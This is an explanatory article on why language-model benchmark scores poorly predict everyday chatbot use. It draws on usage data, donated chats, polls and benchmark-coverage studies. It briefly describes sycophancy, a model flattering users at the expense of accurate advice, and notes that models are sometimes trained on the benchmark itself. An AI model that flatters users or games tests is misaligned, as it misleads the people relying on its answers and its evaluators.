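# Why the everyday uses of large language models are hard to predict from their benchmark results

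## What benchmark scores and usage figures measure

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue any text it receives. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes its scores on standard tests, and most are higher than the old ones. A forecaster can't tell from these scores alone whether ordinary people will use chatbots more as a result, or use them for other things. The scores count correct answers to fixed questions, while usage figures count people and messages, so predicting usage from scores takes several steps.

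### From a language model to a chatbot

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit the training text, much of which comes from the internet. At this stage the model doesn't really converse. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, because questions on the internet often come in lists.

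To turn this into a chat model, developers train it further on example conversations with good replies. They then train it on comparisons, in which people, or models used in their place, pick the better of two answers, and the training makes that kind of answer more likely. Since 2024 the leading developers have also trained heavily on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The resulting "reasoning models" write out long working before they reply. Like most benchmarks, this training depends on answers that a machine can mark.

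The public uses the model through a chat app or website, which adds hidden instructions, memory, tools, defaults and limits. Software developers use it through an API, a programming interface that sends text to the model and returns its reply. Most benchmark runs use the API, and Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that the app can score differently than the API on the same questions.

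### How answers become a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Take an invented multiple-choice item: which gas do plants take in to make sugar, (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) helium or (D) methane? The answer key holds B. A short program finds the letter in the model's reply, compares it with the key and records a 1 or a 0. The model's score is the average over all the items. (Blind guessing on four options gets 25%, so the informative part of the scale starts there and not at zero.)

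Automatic scoring works for multiple-choice questions, but the software must first find the model's answer, which may be in the middle of a paragraph. Wang and colleagues searched replies for set text patterns and used a small language model as a backup to extract the answer. They ran every item five times, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Then they checked 1,280 items by hand, mostly ones that the software had marked wrong or could not read, and agreed with it on 98.7% of them.

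Open-ended requests have no answer key. For example, a woman might want help writing to her brother, who has not spoken to her since their father's funeral. Whether a reply is good depends on what happened at the funeral, whether she means to apologise or expects an apology, and whether the message would sound like her. She cares about how her brother responds, which would become clear weeks later or never. A program can check that the reply contains a message, and that it stays under a hundred words if she asked for that. To judge anything else, benchmark designers have to pay people or have a second language model grade the reply against written criteria. If they use a model, the score depends partly on the grading model's biases.

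Sometimes benchmark designers replace a question that has no answer key with a related one that doesn't need a key. One benchmark that Wang and colleagues ran uses posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. Each post is paired with a version in which the blame is reversed, and the score depends on how often the model sides with the writer both times. This is a good measure of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, but a model could score perfectly and still give poor advice about the quarrel.

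### Saturation and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models get nearly everything right, so the benchmark no longer separates them. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument that responds only within a certain range. A kitchen scale that stops at five kilograms, for example, can't show which of two suitcases is heavier. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

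Epoch AI's way round this is to stitch many benchmarks together into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its index value), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three jointly from all the results and excludes any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

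Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the last two come from putting higher index values into the same formula.

| Model's index value | Expected score, WeirdML | Expected score, ARC-AGI |
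| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 | 82% | 98% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A rise from 140 to 150 on the index adds 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI, but a rise from 164 to 174 adds about two. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would conclude that progress had stopped.

The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Epoch AI puts that trend at a rise of 14 points a year in the top score since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

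Epoch AI treats the index as linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean tasks about seven times as long each year. There is no such conversion into messages or users. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes the linear reading. It argues that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increment as the step from 115 to 130. The dispute has limited importance for forecasting everyday use, because even a perfectly even scale of capability would not measure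 how useful a model is to any particular person.

A single score also averages over differences that users might notice. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose overall score was then 166, scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, where the lower-ranked Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI refits the index as results come in, so these values shift a little over time. Most of what people ask a chatbot is neither mathematics nor software engineering. The scores of versions within one model family differ far more than Astra's two subject scores, so readers need to know which version a headline score belongs to. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores about 162, while GPT-5.5 Instant, released twelve days later, scores about 144, below a model from April 2025.

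Epoch AI has also tried the top models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. This shows a gap between score and use in a case where the same organisation measured both. Most everyday requests are easier than professional research, so the models may still satisfy ordinary users.

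### Counting messages and people

Usage figures count either messages or conversations. A message is one piece of text that a user sends, and a conversation is all the messages and replies in a single chat. Someone who fixes a spreadsheet over forty messages in one chat adds forty to a count of messages but only one to a count of conversations. A usage share is the percentage of all messages or conversations that fall into one category of use. A classifier, now usually another language model, assigns the categories.

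Every usage share is a percentage of a particular set of messages, and that set leaves out some uses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only messages on the consumer plans. It excludes the coding product Codex and the versions for businesses and schools, and OpenAI acknowledges that it therefore understates use at work and in education. The share of messages devoted to a use can also fall while their number grows. If writing help goes from 10% of one billion messages to 8% of two billion, it grows from 100 million messages to 160 million.

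Active users are the people who use a product at least once in a given day, week or month. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines a weekly active user as someone who sent a message in the past seven days. A person who asked only for a pancake recipe that week therefore counts as much as one who talks to the chatbot for three hours a day.

OpenAI aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users as AI rivalry* (Hess, 2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) is dated 31 July 2026, seven months after that deadline. A target isn't quite a forecast, but no outsider has better data on ChatGPT's users. At the end of September, OpenAI reported over 1.2 billion weekly users (Sina, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026), and in early December it again reported 1.2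 billion. Because these figures are rounded, ChatGPT could have gained tens of millions of users in those two months or none. Many people also use more than one chatbot, so adding up the companies' totals would count them more than once.

The December announcement also put paying subscribers above 100 million, about one weekly user in twelve. OpenAI reported 50 million in February, but Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out that the February number covered consumer plans and the December number includes business ones. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports more than 9 million paying business users in February, so the combined total grew from about 59 million to 100 million, or roughly 70%.

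None of these figures shows whether people stay. For that, an analyst needs a cohort, the group of people who started using a product or model in the same period, and its retention:

retention after time t = members of the cohort still using the product at time t ÷ all members of the cohort

Active users can rise while retention falls. Here is an invented chatbot whose maker releases a much better model in February, to great publicity:

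| Month | New users | Back from January's cohort | Back from February's | Back from March's | Active users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 1,000 | | | | 1,000 |
| February | 2,000 | 600 | | | 2,600 |
| March | 4,000 | 500 | 900 | | 5,400 |
| April | 500 | 450 | 700 | 1,200 | 2,850 |

In March there were more than five times as many active users as in January. But one-month retention was already falling, from 60% for the January cohort (600 of 1,000) to 45% for February's (900 of 2,000), and it would reach 30% for March's. The count of active users didn't reveal this decline as long as new users kept arriving.

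OpenAI tracks cohorts of users but published no retention rate with its June 2026 data. It reported that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count is cumulative, so it can't fall even if someone tries ten kinds of task and gives up nine. The sample covers accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026. OpenAI followed their activity to the end of May, so only accounts from the first six or seven weeks had been open for six months. The sample also excludes people who sent nothing in their first 28 days.

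The other common measure of habit is the ratio of daily to monthly active users:

stickiness = average daily active users ÷ monthly active users

If a product has 1,000 users in a thirty-day month and 300 on an average day, the ratio of daily to monthly users is 0.3, and the average person used it on nine days. Everyone might have used it about twice a week, or about 28% might have used it every day and the rest only once. Those two patterns would lead to very different predictions about the product. OpenAI's headline figures are weekly, so nobody can calculate this ratio from them.

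### From a higher score to a daily habit

A better benchmark score leads to habitual use only if four things happen in order. First, the benchmark has to cover the task people have, or one close enough that the improvement carries over. Second, the improvement has to hold up in practice, where users may leave out important facts and the product may not run the version that earned the score. Third, people have to like the result, which is not the same as its being more accurate. Fourth, they have to keep coming back after the novelty wears off. If each step had an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones had, the chance of all four happening would be only 41%. Use can also grow without any of these steps, for instance because the company cuts the price or puts the chatbot inside an app that people already have open.

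## Finding out what people use chatbots for now

Forecasters need to know what people use chatbots for before they can judge whether a benchmark covers those tasks. Companies can sort the messages on their own servers. They have by far the most messages, but outsiders can't read them. Outside researchers can ask people to donate their chat histories, which lets them study whole conversations, though only from people willing to share them. Pollsters can ask people how they use chatbots. Their surveys depend on respondents' memory and honesty, but they can cover every chatbot at once and reach people who use none.

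### How OpenAI sorts messages without reading them

The most detailed company data comes from OpenAI Signals, a regular release about messages to ChatGPT. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard introduced its method in the 2025 working paper *How People Use ChatGPT*.

For version 3.0 of Signals, released on 26 October 2026, OpenAI randomly sampled 1,000,000 messages from each month between July 2024 and September 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. They come from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). As in its earlier usage reports, OpenAI leaves out business accounts and Codex, its coding agent (a system that carries out a task in several steps with tools, instead of only replying). It also leaves out deleted accounts, people who have opted out of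 letting OpenAI train models on their chats, and accounts without a declared age of at least 18, so homework questions from 15-year-olds who gave their real age are missing.

Software then strips names and other personal details from each message, and a language model classifies it. In the first release of Signals, this model was GPT-5 mini, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*. It is also given up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, with at most 5,000 characters of each. David Deming, one of the paper's authors, explains on his blog forklightning that this is a compromise. A single message often makes no sense alone, but many people keep one conversation going and jump between topics, so a single label for the whole conversation wouldn't work either.

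OpenAI printed the classifier's instructions in its guide to version 1.0. The classifier must choose one of 24 labels (Rijo counts 23 in version 3.0), each with examples. "My car won't start; what should I try?" is how-to advice, and "Is turkey bacon halal?" belongs to cooking and recipes. If a message fits several labels, the classifier picks the one most relevant to the last thing the user wrote. OpenAI then groups the labels into seven topics. Surprisingly, a request for a mortgage spreadsheet counts as multimedia, as does one for a picture of an astronaut riding a unicorn.

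Separate classifiers label whether a message is part of someone's work, and whether the user is asking for information, getting something done or just expressing something. The classifiers have no information about the user's job, so OpenAI's example of a personal message, "does ice reduce pimples?", would probably get the same label if a dermatologist sent it from the clinic.

To check the classifiers, Chatterji and colleagues compared their labels with human ones on conversations from WildChat, a public collection from a third-party chatbot whose users agreed to share their chats. In a post also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critic on the blog Thoughtful Technologist objects that the check used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with each other. The small number matters most for rare uses. If 2% of conversations are about relationships, a sample of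 149 contains about three, which is too few to estimate an error rate. WildChat's users are also unusual. In *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that WildChat overstates programming by a factor of four to seven compared with their own broader sample.

Before publishing, OpenAI adds random noise to the counts, so that nobody can work out from the figures whether they include a particular message. The technique is called differential privacy. For any possible published result, it guarantees that

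probability with the message ≤ e^ε × (probability without it) + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. Version 1.0 used ε = 2, so including one message could make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a near-zero term, δ. Version 3.0 uses ε = 1 for July to September 2026, which lowers the factor to about 2.7, and a looser setting for earlier months. Rijo reports these settings in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026), and adds that OpenAI suppresses any cell with 100 or fewer messages.

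How much noise this adds depends on how much one message can change the published counts. In version 1.0, a message could appear in 21 breakdowns with a weight of at most 1.5 in each, so its combined effect was at most √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.9. For ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, OpenAI's formula gives a typical error of roughly 20 messages per count, which a correction for sampling reduces further. An error of 20 hardly changes a count of 28,000 but changes a count of 200 by a tenth. The noise is therefore negligible for the worldwide share of practical guidance but could matter a lot for self-expression in Wyoming.

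### What people send to ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* was the first large account of what ordinary people do with a chatbot. Chatterji and colleagues report that by July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. Deming writes on forklightning that 28.3% were for practical guidance, 28.1% for writing and 21.3% for seeking information. Tutoring alone made up 10.2%, more than twice the share for programming, which was 4.2%, far lower than he had expected. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and did neither in 11%.

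By September 2026, practical guidance was well ahead of writing:

| Topic | What it includes | Share of messages, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical guidance | How-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health, fitness and beauty | 28.1% |
| Writing | Editing, personal messages, translation, summaries, fiction | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | Facts, products, recipes | about 20% |
| Multimedia | Making and analysing images, other media | 8.8% |
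| Technical help | Programming, calculation, data analysis | 4.6% |
| Self-expression, and other or unknown | Small talk, relationships, role play; questions about the model, unclear messages | about 17% together |

Most of the figures are from Rijo. The figure for seeking information, one message in five, is from *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) and is about the same as the figure for writing. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others. With a million messages, the sampling error on the largest share is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the main uncertainty is in how the classifier sorts messages into categories. For example, a person who asks how to get rid of weeds wants practical guidance, but one who asks which weedkiller to buy is seeking information.

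Work accounted for 32.2% of the messages, but only about a quarter of those on the free plan. In the United States, the most common work activity was making decisions, at 21.6% of work requests, according to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026). This category is hard to use in forecasting because it includes both a shop owner wondering whether to open on Sundays and an engineer choosing between two alloys, and a better model might help one of them much more than the other.

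The 2025 paper and Signals are less comparable than they look because they use different sampling methods. For the paper, the researchers drew a random sample of conversations and then took one message from each. For Signals, OpenAI samples messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight. If there were only two conversations, a single question about boiling eggs and a nineteen-message exchange about a divorce, the paper's method would give each topic a 50% share, while the Signals method would give the divorce 95%.

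The choice of counting rules can change a share by several points. In the paper, 53% of messages in June 2024 were unrelated to work. In version 3.0 the figure for July 2024 is 48.4%, as Rijo points out. One month of real change might explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. The paper's 73% for mid-2025 and the 67.8% for September 2026 also come from different counting rules, so the drop between them doesn't by itself show that people had begun to use ChatGPT more for work. To measure a trend, a forecaster should take both figures from the same version of the data.

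Comparable 2026 figures for Claude, Copilot and Gemini are hard to find. They could help explain the low share of programming in OpenAI's data, since a reader of forklightning suggested that programmers simply prefer Copilot and Claude. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index about Claude, but Deming notes that it classifies only the messages that match a job task, whereas he and his co-authors classified all messages. A worried father's question about a rash would probably count in OpenAI's data but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic has also studied personal conversations separately and published an *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"*, but that work dates from June 2025.

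### Donated conversations and the share of health

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is the largest of the donated collections. A panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, or about one conversation per person per week. A language model assigned each conversation one of 28 main subjects, based on the person's messages.

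Health and medicine came first, with 10.2% of conversations, ahead of work and making images. When the researchers instead had a classifier check every conversation for health topics, including emotional support, the share was 22%. Emotional support made up a fifth of those conversations, so it can explain at most about 4.4 points of the 12-point difference. Much of the rest presumably comes from conversations that were mainly about something else, such as a request for a week of dinners for a father with diabetes. The main subject is food, but the answer should take the diabetes into account.

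Nearly half of the panel (49%) had at least one conversation in which health was the main subject or a secondary one. All three figures are correct, but they have different uses. The 49% is useful for estimating how many people a better medical model could reach, the 22% for estimating how much of ChatGPT's traffic it could affect, and the 10.2% for comparing health with other subjects on the list.

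None of the three has an exact counterpart in OpenAI's data. OpenAI's health label also covers fitness, beauty and self-care, so a question about shaping eyebrows gets the same label as one about chest pain. But a question about recent cancer research goes under specific information, which is part of a different topic.

Labels can mislead in the Rutgers data too. About 7.8% of conversations involve politics, government or law, and 53% of these concern the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. A forecaster who expected use in this category to rise and fall with the news would be wrong about more than half of it.

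What people use chatbots for also depends on the time of year. Rutgers found that questions about schoolwork climb in late August, fall by half over winter break and decline again in summer. OpenAI's September snapshot therefore comes from a busy part of the school year, and comparing it with the following December could show a drop in tutoring unrelated to any model. Comparing one September with the next avoids this. Use also varies by hour, with the share of conversations about health peaking at about one in eight around 5 and 6 in the morning.

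The panel is also limited to one country, one chatbot and people who volunteered. People with the most embarrassing chats are presumably the least likely to volunteer, which would lower the figures for emotional and sexual topics in particular.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied use outside the rich countries by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Work accounted for 20.8% of the conversations and coursework for 19.6%, and most of the rest were personal. They sorted the conversations first with OpenAI's 24 labels and then with software that groups similar conversations without preset labels. The second method showed that health and wellness was the most common theme in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%). OpenAI's labels had scattered these conversations among broader categories.

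This sample may not represent typical chatbot users. The average user had 162 conversations but the median user had 60, so a minority of heavy users supplied most of the data, and the shares describe them better than the typical person. The researchers also recruited through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. People who already earn money online are likely to ask about it more than others do, which may have raised the reported 10–17% share of conversations about finance and ways of earning money online.

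### What people tell pollsters

Chat logs show what people typed, but rarely why. Yam (2026) asked people for their reasons directly in the Pew Research Center report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. Some use chatbots to make their own diagnoses, while others want to learn more about lab results or something a doctor has told them. The same question about cholesterol could come from either group, but a more accurate model might change their behaviour in different ways, because the first group uses the chatbot instead of seeing a doctor and the second uses it after a visit.

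According to Yam, nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health finds the information helpful. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who tried them and found them useless have probably stopped and so aren't counted. Pew's respondents are less positive about other people's use. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), Yam reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who turn to them for social and mental health support.

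ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) rounds up several polls from June in which Americans report using chatbots more, including for health, while remaining sceptical of the companies that make them. Polls like these can include business users, people who opted out of OpenAI's data and people who have never used a chatbot. However, Chatterji and colleagues point out that there are reasons to expect bias when people report their own use. Someone who asked about a mole in March may have forgotten by August, or may prefer not to tell a stranger.

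Surveys also usually count people, and a use that many people have tried can still be a tiny part of what they do with chatbots. This is the main reason estimates of emotional use differ so much.

### How common therapy and companionship are

An article in *Harvard Business Review* ranked "therapy and companionship" as the top use of generative AI. In OpenAI's data, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and Deming writes on forklightning that the article's claim is "not true at all in our data". He points out that the ranking came from conversations on forums such as Reddit and Quora. People tend to post about uses that moved or worried them, and hardly anyone posts about routine ones such as translating a washing machine manual. Forum posts can therefore show that a use exists, but they are a poor way to estimate its share.

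The 1.9% also covers only one label, and some emotional messages fall under others. In OpenAI's instructions, "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" is an example of games and role play, which United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* gives as another 0.4%. Telling the chatbot about an awesome day and asking about its day counts as small talk, and asking for tips on reducing stress counts as health and self-care. The woman who wants help writing to her estranged brother would count under personal writing, however upset she was. The share of messages with some emotional purpose must therefore be higher than 1.9%, but the published totals don't show how much higher.

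OpenAI also has an interest in reporting a low share for emotional support. Its researchers called therapy-type use "fairly small" a week after the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into chatbots that act as companions, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. Outsiders can't run a different classifier on the same messages, but the Rutgers panel is a useful check because the university had its own data and used a different definition. Its figure for emotional support, 4.4%, is more than twice OpenAI's but less than half the share of the largest subject.

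Surveys give a much higher figure. *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI* (Wong, 2026) summarises a survey in which 34.1% of Americans aged 18 to 24 said they had at some point used a chatbot for mental health.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Rutgers University | Conversations that involve emotional support | about 4.4% |
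| Wong | US adults aged 18–24 who have ever used a chatbot for mental health | 34.1% |
| *Harvard Business Review* | Uses that people discuss on forums | ranked first |

These results can all be true. Suppose a hundred young adults each have 52 conversations a year, the average in the Rutgers panel. If 34 of them talk to the chatbot about their mental health three times each, that makes 102 conversations out of 5,200, or 2%. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how many people use chatbots for therapy and how often they do, and a figure such as "a third of young people" or "2% of messages" gives only part of that.

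Emotional use seems to be growing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a slow but steady rise in reflective, companion-like conversations in all four countries they studied. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), by Karnam and colleagues, covers 825,000 interactions that 300 people donated under European data-protection law. The paper reports substantial growth in conversations about health and mental health, and participants more often treated ChatGPT as a companion. With only 300 volunteers, a few very attached users could account for much of this trend, but the larger study found a trend in the same direction.

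Message counts also don't measure how much a use matters to its users. The Nightly reports that in August 2025 OpenAI decided to shut down GPT-4o, an older model, then reversed the decision after some users protested that they had formed valuable relationships with it. Recipes may well account for more messages than such relationships do, but very few people would protest like that over losing a recipe finder.

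## Comparing what benchmarks test with what people ask

Usage shares become useful for forecasting once they can be compared with matching shares for the benchmark. Researchers sort the benchmark's questions into the same categories as people's messages and look for categories that are large in one set and small in the other. Sorting by topic alone isn't enough. "What does an alternator do?" and "My car won't start; what should I try?" are both about cars, but a model could answer the first perfectly and still tell the second driver to replace the wrong part.

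### Six capabilities and nineteen benchmarks

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, sorted uses by what the model has to do. They began with 21 job tasks from a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers. According to the study's ratings, ChatGPT could halve the working time on each of these tasks. They grouped the tasks into six capabilities, then checked these against more than four million prompts to Claude, which Anthropic had matched to job tasks. The 100 most common tasks made up just over half of the prompts, and Miller and Tang assigned each one to one or more capabilities by hand.

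| Capability | Example | Share of use | Closest benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical assistance | "Why won't my code run?" | 65.1% | WebDev Arena (people vote on web pages built by two models) |
| Reviewing work | "Check my report for tone and clarity" | 58.9% | None |
| Generation | A product description for a shop | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena's creative writing section |
| Information retrieval | "Who wrote Macbeth?" | 16.6% | SimpleQA (short factual questions) |
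| Summarisation | An article in three bullet points | 16.6% | FACTS Grounding or MRCR |
| Data structuring | Converting a reference list to another style | 4.0% | None |

The examples are from the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?*, Miller's plain-language summary of the study. The shares add up to 187% because one task can need several capabilities.

Miller and Tang collected 19 benchmarks from the release notes of seven AI companies and found that they covered three of the six capabilities: technical assistance, information retrieval and summarisation. Even this count overstates the coverage. MRCR, for instance, requires a model to find particular passages planted in a long artificial text, which is only part of writing a good summary. A wider search found tests of generation, but no widely used test of reviewing work or data structuring.

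The gap in reviewing work is probably smaller than 58.9% suggests, because Miller and Tang count correcting errors in existing software as both technical assistance and reviewing work, and SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks on their list, tests this. Feedback on things like essays and emails is the part left untested. Their shares also come from Claude prompts matched to job tasks, so they are weak evidence about private use.

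They also found that hardly any benchmark measured how much time or effort a model saves. Some developers now publish timings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Someone who wants an online form filled in may care more about saving 35 minutes than about the higher score.

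### Topic, intent and form in questions about climate change

A comparison within a single subject can go into more detail. In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) compared about 6,000 questions that people had asked chatbots with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions that language models generated from textbooks. The chatbot questions came from WildChat, a similar public collection called LMSYS-Chat-1M, and a climate chatbot for the French public.

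A language model gave each question up to three labels for its topic, three for the user's intent and three for the form of answer the user expected. The labels were in order of relevance, and earlier ones got more weight. If a question's topics were energy transition first and climate policy second, it counted two-thirds towards energy transition and one-third towards policy. Adding up the weights gives each set of questions a profile, and Liu and colleagues compared profiles with a standard measure, cosine similarity:

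similarity = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² × √Σqᵢ²)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i in the two sets. The result is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the sets have no category in common. The three sets of real questions had topic similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 with one another, so the mix of topics people ask about doesn't seem to depend much on which chatbot they use.

Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points higher than its share of the real questions, and climate policy and the energy transition were almost absent from the benchmark. As much as 60% of the benchmark tested looking up facts, roughly 40 points more than in real use, where people more often wanted advice or a piece of writing. The benchmark called for single values, brief statements or multiple-choice answers, while users mostly expected paragraphs and lists.

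The difference in topics might have caused the differences in intent and form, since questions about the atmosphere may be more factual. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only questions about atmospheric science, and both differences remained. Adding multiple-choice questions about carbon taxes would make the benchmark's topics more realistic, but the benchmark still wouldn't test what people ask for.

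The numbers apply to one benchmark, ClimaQA, whose graduate-level science questions were unlikely to include everyday requests such as writing a letter to a local councillor. Liu and colleagues also kept only the first message of each conversation, which leaves out follow-up questions. However, the method works for any benchmark with public questions. It may not need chat logs, because the topics of climate questions on Reddit closely resembled those put to chatbots, with similarities of at least 0.85. Forum posts were a poor guide to how common therapy is among all uses of chatbots, but they may be a reasonable substitute for chat logs within one subject.

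### Finding gaps from inside a model

In both of these studies, people chose the categories, so a gap that no category covered would stay hidden. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from a model instead. While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Each feature tends to become active on one kind of text, and a language model writes a label for it, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

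Bohacek and colleagues ran the questions of ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and calculated

coverage of a feature = its total activation on the benchmark ÷ the average total activation of all features

A coverage of 1 is average for that benchmark, and 0 means that the feature never became active. Each question's activation was first averaged over its tokens so that long questions wouldn't dominate. One of the features with the highest coverage was for discussions of English football, especially the Manchester teams. About 1% of the features (314) were missing from all ten benchmarks, including one for an assistant explaining why it needs more information. That matters for everyday use, because a good reply to the woman who wants to write to her estranged brother might well begin by asking what happened at the funeral.

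Many of the gaps are harmless, since a mathematics test doesn't need to cover football. A language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of Llama's features to be relevant, depending on the benchmark. The method also can't find a gap for anything the model has no feature for, and it gives a feature people need every day the same weight as one they need once in their lives. A forecaster could correct the weighting by running real conversations through the same model and looking for features that are common in them but rare in the benchmarks.

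Some of the results are easy to check by hand. For example, Bohacek and colleagues found that SWE-bench has little on compilers or computer security, and none of the twelve software projects its tasks come from is a compiler or a security tool.

### Why tests cluster on mathematics, code and exams

Benchmarks favor exam questions and coding tasks largely because they are quick to grade. A program can mark a thousand multiple-choice answers in seconds, and it can run a model's code to see whether the code works. A person who took ten minutes to judge each of a thousand letters would need 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work, for each model. Exams also come with answer keys. Liu and colleagues considered building a benchmark directly from users' climate questions, but such questions are open-ended and depend on context, so reference answers are hard to get in large numbers.

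Tests that are easy to mark aren't always marked correctly. Miller and Tang cite an error rate of 57% in the virology section of MMLU, a widely used set of academic multiple-choice questions. But such tests are hard to give up because developers can conveniently run them on every new version of a model.

Developers train reasoning models on the same kinds of checkable task that benchmarks use, so models are likely to improve most on those tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes also train models to do well on the benchmark itself. A 20-point rise on a coding test is therefore weak evidence that advice about a leaking tap has improved as much.

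### Weighting gains by use

To combine gains on different tasks, a forecaster can weight each one by how often people do the task:

expected gain = Σ (usage share of a use × improvement on that use)

Suppose that a new model is 20 points better at technical help and 4 points better at practical guidance, and no better at anything else. With OpenAI's shares of ChatGPT messages for September 2026, the sum is:

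| Use | Share of messages | Improvement | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical help | 4.6% | 20 points | 0.92 |
| Practical guidance | 28.1% | 4 points | 1.12 |
| Everything else | 67.3% | 0 points | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.04 |

The small improvement in guidance adds more to the weighted average gain than the large improvement in technical help, which would have to reach about 24 points to add as much. A typical launch announcement would give the opposite impression. If it listed five coding tests and one test of practical guidance, the average gain across those tests would be 17 points, more than eight times the weighted average gain.

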